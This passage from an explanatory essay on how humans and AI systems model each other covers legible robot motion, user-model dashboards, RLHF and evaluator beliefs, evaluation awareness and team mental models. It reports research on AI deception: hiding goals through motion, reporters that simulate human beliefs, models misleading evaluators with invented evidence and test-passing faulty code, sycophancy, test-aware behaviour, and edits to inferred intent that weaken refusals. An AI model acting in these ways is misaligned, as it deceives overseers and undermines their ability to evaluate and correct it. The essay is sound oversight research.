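where P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was beforehand. The legibility of the whole path is a weighted average of the probability she gives to the true goal, G*:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | motion up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, so the robot scores better if she guesses correctly sooner.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot reaches for the right-hand of two objects, and an observer initially considers both equally likely to be its goal. Partway along a straight reach, the detour is 0 for the right-hand object and 0.3 for the left-hand one, so she gives the right-hand object a probability of 57%. If the hand swings out to the right instead, the detours are 0.5 and 2, and the probability is 82%. The swing makes the goal clearer but the motion less predictable, because the 0.5 detour multiplies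 the predictability score by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

In the earlier notation, the robot uses an A(H(A)), an estimate of the observer's model of the robot. The cost C describes what she expects the robot to do, which may differ from what is efficient for its motors.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the scores on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. The predictable paths matched expectations better than the legible ones by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, though this difference did not appear for HERB. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earned more points for faster correct answers. They averaged 6.75 points on the legible paths and 5.73 on the predictable ones, compared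 with 2.5 for random guessing. Both effects were small.

The researchers then asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, while another expected it to push against that object as a prop. The robot's model of its observers was wrong because they had such different expectations of how it would move.

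In a second experiment, people inferred the dot's goal better as its path became more exaggerated, up to a point, after which further exaggeration did not help. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. The formula assumes that the observer is choosing between the listed goals, which these people had stopped doing. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap how far a path may depart from what people expect. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still uses the two measures and also warns that exaggeration can make motion less predictable.

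Legibility applies to more than robot arms. Other researchers have used the same mathematics to plan the flight of small drones and a robot's requests for help in ordinary language. A software agent could also act legibly. For example, before reorganising a company's files, it could create a folder called "duplicates to review", so that a supervisor could see what it was doing before it moved anything.

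Legible behaviour can also improve the system's model of the person. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier studies found that legible motion can elicit more informative feedback. This makes sense because a supervisor who knows what the robot is trying to do can tell it whether the goal is wrong or only the method.

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same calculation to deception, since a robot that can work out which path best reveals its goal can also work out which path best hides it. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses it to plan motion that is easy or hard to read when there are several observers. A good A(H(A)) therefore improves an overseer's understanding only if the system uses it for that.

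### Systems that explain themselves

Interpretability research tries to explain why AI systems behave as they do, usually by inspecting their internal workings. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should also take the initiative in helping people understand them over several turns of conversation. In this "agentic interpretability", the AI builds a model of what a person knows and where she is confused, A(H), and uses it to improve her model of the AI, H(A).

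Kim and colleagues argue that the AI teacher needs a model of its human student. Without one, it would have to guess what she needs or explain everything at length, and she would have to keep reminding it that, say, she knows no string theory. They imagine a chess system teaching a player a concept that no human has discovered. If the system's model of her includes that she understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, it can set puzzles just beyond what she could solve alone. They also imagine an assistant, trained on the whole history of a software project, including its failed experiments, that points out what a developer has overlooked.

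Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed approach relies on a cooperative model and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, so they think direct inspection may suit high-stakes uses better. They also suggest combining the two methods by switching off or amplifying parts of a model while asking it to explain what has changed, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what researchers can observe directly.

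It would be hard to tell whether such teaching worked. Each person's replies shape the explanation they get, so two people rarely receive the same one. Users' sense of understanding would be an unreliable measure, so researchers would have to test whether the conversation helps people predict the system's behaviour.

An AI system that teaches its overseer could also use what it knows about her to deceive her. *Language Models Model Us* points out that sophisticated deception requires a strong model of the listener's beliefs, because a speaker who says something unbelievable loses the listener's trust. A record of the overseer's misconceptions helps the system correct them, but it also indicates which false statements she is likely to accept.

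### Showing people the system's model of them

Overseers can also look at A(H) themselves. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a chatbot with a panel that shows the system's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The estimates come from linear probes, which are simple formulas that researchers fit to a network's internal activity to estimate one property. Users can change an estimate and see how the answers change. In a study with 19 people, the estimates were 78% accurate after six turns of conversation, and the panel helped participants notice biased behaviour.

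The panel improves the user's model of the system's model of her, H(A(H)), and can do so even when the system is wrong about her. If a chatbot mistakes an experienced nurse for a student, she may not know why its advice is so basic. The panel shows her that the chatbot has assumed she is a student, so she can correct it.

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, the same team (Chen, Wu and colleagues) reports finding such user models in several other chatbots. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) takes a more flexible approach. It trains one network to compress a model's internal activity into a short list of active concepts, and another to answer questions from that list. The method recovered attributes of users and revealed information that the models did not report about themselves, such as their use of a hint.

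Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, wanted to rewrite a model's beliefs about its user as well as read them. Their method uses two copies of the same language model:

1. Give the first copy a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. Record the probability it assigns to each answer.
2. Compress its internal state at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers.
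3. Insert those numbers into the second copy, which has not seen the conversation, and ask it the same questions.
4. Adjust how the numbers are extracted and inserted until the second copy's answers match the first's.

The second copy has no other information about the conversation, so the numbers must contain what the model infers about the user. The researchers edited the numbers to test whether they affect behaviour. In one 8-billion-parameter model, an edit changed the model's answer about the targeted attribute in 78% of trials, compared with 21% for a standard edit to its full internal state and 13% for a random edit. Changing the user's inferred income from middle to low led the model to suggest cheaper travel options. Changing the user's inferred intent affected whether models refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same.

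These results also give dashboard designers reasons for caution. Researchers often train probes on prompts in which the user states or strongly hints at an attribute. Holmov and colleagues found that such probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. A dashboard built with them could test well in the laboratory but mislead ordinary users. Editing one attribute also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time in the same 8-billion-parameter model, so a user who corrected her age might unknowingly alter what the system inferred about her education. And because inferred intent affects refusals, a user who could edit the system's inference about her intent might be able to weaken a safeguard.

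### Adaptation as a moving target

A person builds her model of a system from the behaviour she has seen. If the system adapts to her, its behaviour changes as its model of her changes, so what she learned last month may no longer hold. It may also be untrue for her colleagues. Suppose an assistant represents one manager as careful and another as impatient, and warns only the first about doubtful figures. The first manager could test it thoroughly, find that it always gives these warnings, and wrongly assure the second that it will warn him too.

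Researchers at MIT studied this kind of change using two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a language model. According to MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, context from earlier conversations made four of five models more agreeable when giving personal advice, and a condensed user profile in the model's memory had the greatest effect. Models also began to mirror people's political views in their explanations, but only if they could infer those views accurately, so this harm depended on a better A(H). A user who reads an explanation that matches her politics cannot easily tell that someone else would have received a different one.

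Systems can adapt to a person's identity as well as her history. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities through a coding tool that normally gives the model the user's email address. There were four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and members of the general public. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity and included predicting the model's own choices in a dilemma, estimating whether it could solve a hard problem, grading an answer and responding to a borderline request.

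With the well-known AI figures, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had just said they would, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than with ordinary users. With the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary identities on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence in their behaviour to her.

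Most of these shifts are small, and Zhong and colleagues did not find them obviously harmful. But they matter for oversight because they affect some of the people who study AI systems most closely. Their H(A) may accurately describe how a system treats them but be slightly less accurate about how it treats everyone else.

People can also notice that a system adapts but misunderstand how. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) discusses chatbots designed for companionship. Users rightly observe that the chatbot responds differently as a relationship develops, but many conclude that it has changed as a friend would. Usually the underlying network stays the same, and what changes is the text in an editable file that the software gives to the model at the start of each session. An overseer could make the same mistake about an AI work assistant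 by correcting it once and assuming it has learned, when the correction will last only as long as the note that records it.

Adaptation need not undermine understanding if its rule is simple and visible. A driver can easily learn that her car warns her earlier when she looks away. Users have difficulty when they don't know the system is adapting. Showing them their profile, telling them when it changes and letting them rerun a question with an empty profile would each help them separate what the system does in general from what it does for them.

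### Reward for what an evaluator believes

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model predicts they will prefer. Evaluators' preferences depend on what they believe about an answer, and those beliefs can be wrong.

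Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described an extreme version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people can see the diamond only through a camera. The system may have information that the camera does not show, so its developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about what is really happening. The developers hope for a direct translator, which reports what the system's internal state implies about the diamond. They might instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that.

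| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | Empty stand | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture | Diamond | Stolen | Safe |

If training covers only the first two cases, both reporters score perfectly, so nobody can tell them apart. Adding the third can make matters worse, because the people who label the training examples see a diamond and mark "safe" as correct. Training would then penalise the direct translator for its correct answer. The human simulator is a very accurate A(H), yet it fails in the situations where overseers most need help. This danger also motivates the earlier proposal to build AI systems without human models.

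Lang and colleagues analysed a more ordinary case in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), in which evaluators see only part of what an agent does. An evaluator's estimate of the agent's work equals its true value, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. If the agent with the best ratings is not the agent that does the best work, its evaluators must overestimate it more than they would the best agent, or underestimate it less. Suppose three agents install software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The values are invented:

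| Agent | True value | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Works well and keeps a short log | 6 | 5 |
| Hides its error messages | 4 | 7 |
| Spends time filling the log with proof of its work | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Training on ratings favours both of the worse agents over the first. Lang and colleagues call the second agent's behaviour deceptive inflation and the third's overjustification. As a remedy, they considered giving the learning algorithm a correct model of what the evaluator can see and how she forms her beliefs. In some cases, the algorithm can then infer her values from her ratings. In others, several sets of values fit her ratings equally well, and more ratings of the same kind would not show which set is right. Both the problem and the remedy involve modelling the evaluator, but in the remedy the algorithm uses the model to correct for her blind spots rather than exploit them.

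In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models with standard methods to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each output. Training made people approve of the outputs more often but did not make the outputs more correct. Evaluators became more likely to accept wrong outputs, by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs. Although nobody had instructed them to mislead, the trained models sometimes invented or selected evidence for a wrong answer, and wrote faulty code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

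That experiment used small models that developers have since replaced, and evaluators with more time would have caught more errors. It also doesn't show that the models contained anything like a human simulator. Training can favour a persuasive style because it earns approval, even if the model doesn't represent anybody's beliefs. Fabes and colleagues cite a related result by Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to believe, in all five chatbots they tested. Sharma's team traced it partly to evaluators, who sometimes preferred a convincing answer that confirmed a belief to an accurate one.

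*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a model's assumptions about its user drive this behaviour. The researchers asked language models to describe the users who wrote various messages. For questions about personal conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions. The researchers then used probes to find directions in two models' internal activity that corresponded to such assumptions, and strengthened or weakened those directions while the models wrote. Strengthening the assumption that a user wanted emotional support made the answers more validating, and weakening it made them less so.

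Changing these assumptions reduced sycophancy with less loss of answer quality than targeting sycophancy directly. At the strengths the researchers mainly considered, it lowered a general measure of quality by at most about 10%, while the direct method lowered it by more than 50%. The effects on factual errors were weak, though, and Cheng and colleagues note that an unidentified factor might cause both the assumptions and the behaviour. Contrary to their expectations, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the models hedge more.

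### Awareness of evaluation

Much of what people believe about AI systems comes from tests, so a system that can distinguish a test from real use may give its evaluators a false model of how it behaves outside tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used probes to measure how well the internal activity of 15 models, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, separated tests from deployment. They found that this ability followed a regular mathematical relationship with model size. In *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of a leading model often considered that it might be under evaluation.

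Considering the possibility does not prove that a model behaves differently because of it. Evaluators could once check for some of this by reading a model's written reasoning, but Zhong and colleagues found that this method is becoming less useful. In their comparison across model families, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30% of its reasoning traces and GLM-4.6 did so in 64%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still changed with the user's identity. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception to the decline, mentioning the user in 63% of its traces.

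Zhong and colleagues also note that many safety tests use hypothetical names and made-up companies, so they may miss behaviour that appears only with real people in important positions. Evaluators could make tests more realistic. They could also repeat a test, changing only the user's identity or the signs that it is a test, and see whether the behaviour changes. This second method works even if the model's output never mentions the possibility of a test, but only for cues that the evaluators think to vary.

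### How a user's false beliefs mislead the system

Errors in H(A) also cause errors in A(H). A system that uses people's requests to infer what they want has to assume something about why they asked, and what they ask for depends partly on what they believe the system can do.

Suppose a user uploads a long report and asks for a summary. Beforehand, the system considers it equally likely that she wants a summary or a full analysis. Of users who want a summary, 90% ask for one. Let a be the share of users who want the analysis but ask for a summary anyway. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she wants the analysis is

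P(wants analysis | asks for summary) = 0.5a / (0.5a + 0.5 × 0.9)

If users know that the system can do a full analysis, few who want one will ask for a summary instead. If 10% of them do (a = 10%), the chance that a user who asks for a summary wants a full analysis is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%, so the system can reasonably summarise. But if users wrongly think that a full analysis is impossible, most who want one will ask for a summary. If 90% of them do (a = 90%), the chance is 0.45 / 0.90, or 50%. That is the same as before the user asked, so her request gives the system no information about which of the two she wants.

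A system that didn't allow for this false belief would still put the chance that a user who asks for a summary wants the analysis at 10%. Among 1,000 such users, 900 would ask for a summary, and the system would estimate that 90 of them wanted the analysis when 450 did. The error could also sustain itself. If everyone who wants the analysis asks for either that or a summary, the false belief cuts their requests for the analysis from 450 to 50. Developers who looked only at requests might conclude that few people want the feature and make it harder to find, which would lead even more users to think it doesn't exist.

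A second-order model helps here. If the system estimates that 60% of users hold the false belief, then a = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, and the chance that she wants the analysis is about 39%. That is too high to ignore, so the system should mention that it can also do a full analysis and ask which she would prefer. This corrects her model of the system, which can then use her reply to correct its model of her.

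Cheng and colleagues provide evidence that the same words can mean different things depending on whether people address them to an AI system or a person. They gave one group of participants statements that implicitly sought reassurance and asked what kind of support the writer wanted. In 94% of cases, participants answered reassurance or emotional support. Another group imagined putting the same statements to an AI system, and they expected reassurance or emotional support in 58% of cases and objective information in the rest. For posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the share fell from 68% to 54%. The language models missed this difference because they generally assumed that the user wanted validation.

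The size of this gap is uncertain because one group judged what a writer wanted, while the other said what they would expect, and people can expect information from an AI system without wanting it. And 58% is still a majority, so a model that guessed "reassurance" would be right about those statements more often than not, though it would be overconfident. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models learned their assumptions from conversations between people, which is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

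These errors can reinforce each other. A woman who believes that AI systems are objective describes a quarrel with her sister and asks whether she was wrong. The system infers that she wants comfort and tells her she did nothing wrong. She takes this as an impartial verdict and perhaps describes the next quarrel with more confidence that she is right. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research which found that sycophantic answers do more harm to people who see AI as objective. They also analysed eight very long conversations involving six people who had suffered serious psychological harm after chatbots encouraged their delusions. As the conversations went on, two of the three language models that assessed them increasingly assumed that the user was seeking support or validation, while the third assumed this less.

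## What mutual compatibility adds to two accurate models

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' second property requires representations to be "mutually compatible" as well as appropriate. Control therefore takes more than two accurate models, even though errors in either can spread to the other. Compatibility concerns how the two models relate to each other, which is separate from how accurately each represents its object.

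Requiring the two models to be compatible as well as accurate adds something only if joint action can fail when both models are accurate. The example of incompatibility in which driver and car each represent the other as in control does not show this. At least one of those models is wrong, so two accurate models would have prevented the problem.

### Accuracy, agreement, compatibility and mutual awareness

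A model is accurate if it matches what it represents. Two models agree if they give the same answers to the same questions, and they are compatible if they fit together well enough for safe joint action. The two parties are mutually aware if each correctly represents what the other's model contains, which requires accurate second-order models. Each of these four properties can be present without the other three, as hypothetical cases involving a partly automated car show.

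| What is present | Case |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | The driver knows that there is a sharp bend ahead, which is missing from the car's map. The software has registered that a tyre is losing pressure. Either fact alone would be harmless. Neither party has both, so nobody slows down. |
| Agreement only | The driver and the software both mistake a pale lorry across the road for open sky. Neither has any information about what the other has detected. |
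| Compatibility only | The driver wrongly thinks that the car cannot detect pedestrians, so she watches for them. The software wrongly classifies her as drowsy, so it keeps a longer distance from the car in front. They disagree on both points without knowing it, and the drive is safe. |
| Mutual awareness only | The speed limit is 80 km/h. The driver thinks it is 100, and the car's map gives 60. A display shows her the map's figure, and the software correctly infers hers. She keeps accelerating and the car keeps braking. |

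These properties partly depend on each other. Two complete and accurate models of the same thing must agree, so accurate models can fail to agree only when they cover different questions, as with the bend and the tyre. Mutual awareness is a kind of accuracy about the other party's model. The drive in the third case was safe only because two errors happened to make both parties more careful.

### Compatible expectations in human teams

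Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat "shared" and "mutually compatible" as near synonyms, but research on human teams gives reasons to separate them. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that expert teams coordinate with little or no talking because their members have compatible expectations, which do not require identical knowledge. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, summarises the idea by saying that such teams develop "compatibility in members' cognitive understanding" of the most important parts of their work. For example, a nurse who hands a surgeon the right clamp before he asks must expect the next step of the operation, but she need not know how to perform it.

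How much knowledge a team should share depends on the task. In *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2011) point out that American football players all need to know the quarterback's plan, but a firefighter doesn't need the details of injuries an ambulance crew is treating. Sharing everything would also take far too much communication. In *Shared mental models and task decomposition*, Lim (2022) adds that only some team members may need similar models, depending on how complex the task is and how it is divided.

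Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for AI agents in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, arguing that people and agents may know different things and even disagree, as long as they understand those differences well enough to coordinate. "Shared" is therefore a reasonable synonym for "compatible" only if one specifies what has to be shared.

### A measure of sharedness

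Catholijn Jonker, who later co-wrote the account of the four properties, had already helped to develop a definition that does this. It first appeared in Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen's *Shared mental models* (2011). Let Q be a set of questions and M a model that answers them. M is shared to extent θ by a group if each member A has a model M_A that meets two conditions:

1. M_A covers all the questions: SO(M, M_A, Q) = 1, where SO stands for subject overlap.
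2. Its answers agree with M's at least to extent θ: Agr(M, M_A, Q) ≥ θ.

The sharedness of M is the highest θ for which this holds. Jonker and colleagues extended the definition to models with several components, whose sharedness they add up using weights for how much each component matters:

sharedness = Σ (weight of component × sharedness of component), where the weights sum to 1

Suppose the questions for a driver and her car cover the car's lane, its speed, the speed limit, the distance to the next vehicle, the weather, the destination, the next exit, the arrival time, the battery charge and who is steering. Let M be the driver's model. The car's software gives the same answers as M except on who is steering, so sharedness is 0.9. That is high given that the disagreement may mean nobody is steering. If the steering question gets half the total weight and the others share the rest, sharedness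 falls to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The weights help, but a weighted sum still lets agreement about the weather make up for disagreement about steering. If the steering question has weight w, the score for this pair is 1 − w. To bring the score close to 0, w must be close to 1, but then a driver and car that agreed only on who was steering would score almost 1. A safer rule would require agreement on every critical question before averaging the rest. The definition allows such a rule, since Jonker and colleagues chose the weighted sum for one case study and expected the best formula to depend on the situation.

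The results of their own pilot experiment also fit a weighted sum badly. Teams of three software agents searched nine rooms for coloured blocks and delivered six of them in a set order of colours. The agents could not see each other, and could see a block only from inside its room. One team did not communicate, one shared what its members had seen, one shared what they intended to do, and one shared both. Sharing only one kind of information helped a little when some colours repeated, but did not help when all six were different. The team that shared both was clearly the fastest in either version.

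In the version with six different colours, each kind of information should therefore have a weight of zero, yet the two together made a clear difference. This makes sense because an agent that knows where the red block is, but doesn't know that another agent has gone to fetch it, will make an unnecessary trip. The pilot involved no people, and its agents always told the truth and believed everything they were told, so its results may not hold for human teams.

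The score also depends on who writes the questions and on the choice of M. Without the question about steering, sharedness would have been 1. If M were a reference model from the manufacturer, the driver and the car might each agree with it on nine questions but each disagree with it on a different question, and would then agree with each other on only eight. The formula also does not measure whether the answers are true.

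### Confusion over who is in control

There are four combinations of what a driver believes about who is steering and what the car's software represents.

| Driver's belief | Software's representation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The driver is steering | The driver is steering | The driver steers |
| The car is steering | The car is steering | The car steers |
| The driver is steering | The car is steering | Both steer, perhaps in different directions |
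| The car is steering | The driver is steering | Nobody steers |

On this question, sharedness is 0 whether both steer or neither does, but the dangers differ. If both steer, the driver will probably feel the wheel resist and realise something is wrong. If neither steers on a straight road, there may be no sign of trouble until the car drifts out of its lane. The danger also depends on the action. If both brake, the car will usually just stop sooner, but if they steer around an obstacle in opposite directions, the car may hit it. An agreement score alone therefore cannot be used to tell whether two models are compatible.

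Agreement about who is steering can also be dangerous, since the driver and the software may both represent the car as steering after its steering motor has failed. They may also give the same answer while disagreeing. If both answer no to "Are you steering?", the driver thinks the car is steering and the software represents the driver as steering. The question therefore has to name the driver or the car, as in "Is the driver steering?"

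"In control" is also ambiguous. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' running example, the car steers while the driver supervises and may overrule it. The car and driver therefore need compatible answers to at least three questions: who is steering, who must watch the road, and who may overrule whom. A driver might know that the car is steering and that she can take the wheel at any time, but not that she must still watch the road.

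### When each leaves it to the other

Accurate beliefs about who is steering would prevent every mismatch in that table, but not the following accident. A lorry is standing in the lane ahead, and both the driver and the car's software have detected it. Both correctly represent the driver as attentive and either of them as able to brake. The driver waits because the car usually brakes. The software waits because its designers wanted to avoid unnecessary emergency stops when an attentive driver could act. The car hits the lorry even though the driver and the software agree about the lorry, the brakes and each other's abilities.

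Their models were inaccurate in that neither party correctly predicted what the other would do, so accuracy about abilities is not enough. But it can be difficult to predict the other party's next action when that action depends on what they expect from you.

Suppose a driver and her car lose 100 points for a collision, 1 point for an unnecessarily hard stop because both brake, and none for a stop in which only one of them brakes. Two arrangements are then stable, one in which only the driver brakes and one in which only the car does. The driver and the car could both have accurate information about all these penalties but not about which arrangement is in force. Mutual compatibility also requires them to follow the same arrangement.

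Braking also seems to be a good default with these numbers. If p is the probability that the other party will brake, the expected loss from braking is p and the expected loss from waiting is 100(1 − p), so waiting is better only if p is above about 99%. A driver whose car has braked in time on 998 of 1,000 occasions might think she has enough evidence to wait. But if she was looking away on most of them, the record is weak evidence of what the car does when it classifies her as attentive. More accurate attention detection could make the record more misleading, because the car would have classified her as inattentive on more of those occasions.

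Second-order models can help. If the software correctly estimated that the driver was waiting for it to brake, it could brake. If she knew that the software was leaving the decision to her, she could brake. Either would be enough, and if both braked, the car would only stop harder. Steering is more difficult. If each party discovers that the other is waiting, both may start to steer at once, then notice the conflict and both let go, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping the same way.

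A rule about who acts can solve this if it is common knowledge. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Exchanging messages that might get lost can never fully establish common knowledge. Suppose the car asks the driver to take over and she presses a button to confirm. She cannot be sure that the car received her confirmation, so the car sends an acknowledgement, but it has no evidence that she noticed it. Each further message would leave the same doubt about whether it got through.

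A safe handover does not need full common knowledge. Suppose the driver misses 1% of requests to take over, and the car's sensors fail to detect her hands 1% of the times she takes the wheel. If the car stops steering as soon as it sends the request, nobody steers in 1% of handovers. If it keeps steering until it detects her hands, a missed request leaves the car steering, and a missed detection leaves both of them steering for a moment. The car then goes unsteered only if its sensors detect hands that are not on the wheel. If it detects no hands, it should slow down and stop.

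This rule requires the car to detect her hands but not to estimate what she believes about the car. A good procedure can therefore replace some second-order modelling, at least in situations its designers anticipated.

### When people wrongly think they agree

A team may not know that it needs such a procedure. Lindley and colleagues interviewed seven members of a machine-learning research team, who described times when everyone thought they were pursuing the same goal but had slightly different ideas of the priorities, the next steps or what would count as success. These differences often went unnoticed until the next meeting. AI agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

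A small team of scientists in the same research found that it helped to have their AI agent ask them structured questions, one at a time, before it began an analysis. Three people once gave three different answers to the same question, and could then resolve the disagreement before the agent acted. But the discussion that led them to agree was often left out of the agent's instructions, so their models of the work became compatible with each other's but not with the agent's. Lindley and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and have not yet tested the framework they built on them.

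In some settings, an AI system can detect a mismatch that none of the people involved has noticed. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, studied teams of three who searched for victims in a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. Players could leave numbered markers outside rooms. For two of them, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "victim here". The third player was told the reverse, and none of the players knew that their instructions might differ.

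An AI agent called ToMCAT tracked which victims each player saw and which markers they then placed, and inferred which player had different instructions about what the markers meant. It did significantly better than chance and about as well as human observers. This was easier than detecting most real misunderstandings, because there were only two possible sets of meanings and the agent's model assumed that exactly one player had the unusual set. The result still suggests that AI models of humans could help find where several overseers misunderstand each other, as well as serving individuals.

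### Evidence from human teams

*Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) tested whether agreement and accuracy both matter in practice, using 71 combat teams in the Singapore Armed Forces. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each member compared 14 statements about tasks and equipment in pairs, rating how closely related the statements in each of the 91 pairs were. They did the same for 14 statements about how the team worked together. A program turned each person's ratings into a network of linked statements.

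The researchers measured agreement by how many links teammates' networks shared, and accuracy by how closely the networks matched the average ratings of three experienced officers. Three weeks later, assessors graded the teams on six exercises, such as reacting to an ambush. The correlations with performance were as follows.

| Subject of the models | Agreement within the team | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
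| Tasks and equipment | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Working together | 0.21 | 0.23 |

For tasks and equipment, agreement and accuracy each predicted performance even after Lim and Klein accounted for the other. They had expected agreement to help more when the models were accurate but found no sign of this, though such combined effects are hard to detect with only 71 teams. Teammates' networks shared only about 20% of their links on average, so even teams that did well had models that were far from identical.

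Resick, Murase and colleagues did find a combined effect in *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, but in a different direction from the one Lim and Klein had expected. In their study, 56 teams of four students ran a simulated city and then dealt with an earthquake. Teams with better models adapted better to the earthquake when their members' models differed, but not when they were similar. This effect appeared with only one of the three methods used to measure the models, so it is unclear how agreement and accuracy interact.

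The broadest evidence comes from DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, who combined 65 studies covering 3,738 teams. They compared studies of matching models, where members' models match each other's or an expert's, with studies of complementary knowledge, where members know different things and know who knows what. After correction for measurement error, complementary knowledge correlated with team performance at 0.44, compared with 0.32 for matching models. The gap was wider, at 0.47 and 0.25, in teams that coordinate physical actions under time pressure, which resemble a driver and a car more closely than committees do.

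This is a good reason not to equate "compatible" with "the same", but the correlation for complementary knowledge may be inflated, because the studies often used broad measures that also covered how well the team coordinated. Studies that measured only whether members had specialised knowledge found a correlation of 0.35, close to the figure for matching models. Knowing different things may therefore help only if people also know whom to rely on for what. Since these are all correlations, teams may also develop better models because they perform well.

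Similarity still has some value. A smaller meta-analysis by the same researchers, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010), combined 23 studies and found that similarity correlated with performance at 0.33. Its correlation with how well teams worked together was 0.22, but this varied greatly with how similarity was measured. Studies that captured how a person's ideas connect found a positive relationship, while those that used simple rating scales found almost none.

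### Updates that make an AI system better and the team worse

An AI system can become more accurate but less compatible with its user. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues had people make decisions with advice from a classifier over 150 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the classifier with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. The team's results got worse if the new version made errors where the old one had been reliable, and improved otherwise.

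A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI system reads 100 medical scans and gets the 20 blurred ones wrong and the 80 sharp ones right. Its user has learned to read the blurred scans herself and gets 18 of them right, so together they get 98 right. An update then reduces the system's errors to 15, five on blurred scans and ten on sharp ones. The user still reads the blurred scans herself and accepts the system's answers on the rest. She gets 18 right and the system gets 70 right, for a total of 88. If all 15 errors had been on blurred scans, the total would still have been 98.

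The loss may be temporary, because the user can learn the new pattern of errors. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, performance stabilized again after the disruption. But a user of medical software might learn the new pattern only after several patients have received a wrong diagnosis.

This is a failure of accuracy in H(A), because the user's model of the system was correct before the update and wrong after it, so it would not persuade someone who thinks that two accurate models are enough. But it shows that developers cannot protect human control by improving only the AI system, since an update that improves the system's performance can also make it harder for overseers to predict.

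Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version with an extra penalty for errors that the old version did not make. This usually makes the new version somewhat less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user to try to improve this trade-off, since people who have seen different cases will have learned different things about the old version. The benefit varied widely between groups of users. Personalisation could also make one overseer's experience a poor guide to how the system will behave for a colleague.

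### How far findings about human teams apply to AI

Lim and Klein, Resick and colleagues, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus all studied teams of people, but people may behave differently when they think a teammate is an AI system. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared human teams with teams in which a human expert secretly controlled an apparent AI member. The human teams did significantly better overall, although not on easy tasks, and gained more from experience. Because an expert made the supposed AI's decisions, a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the gap.

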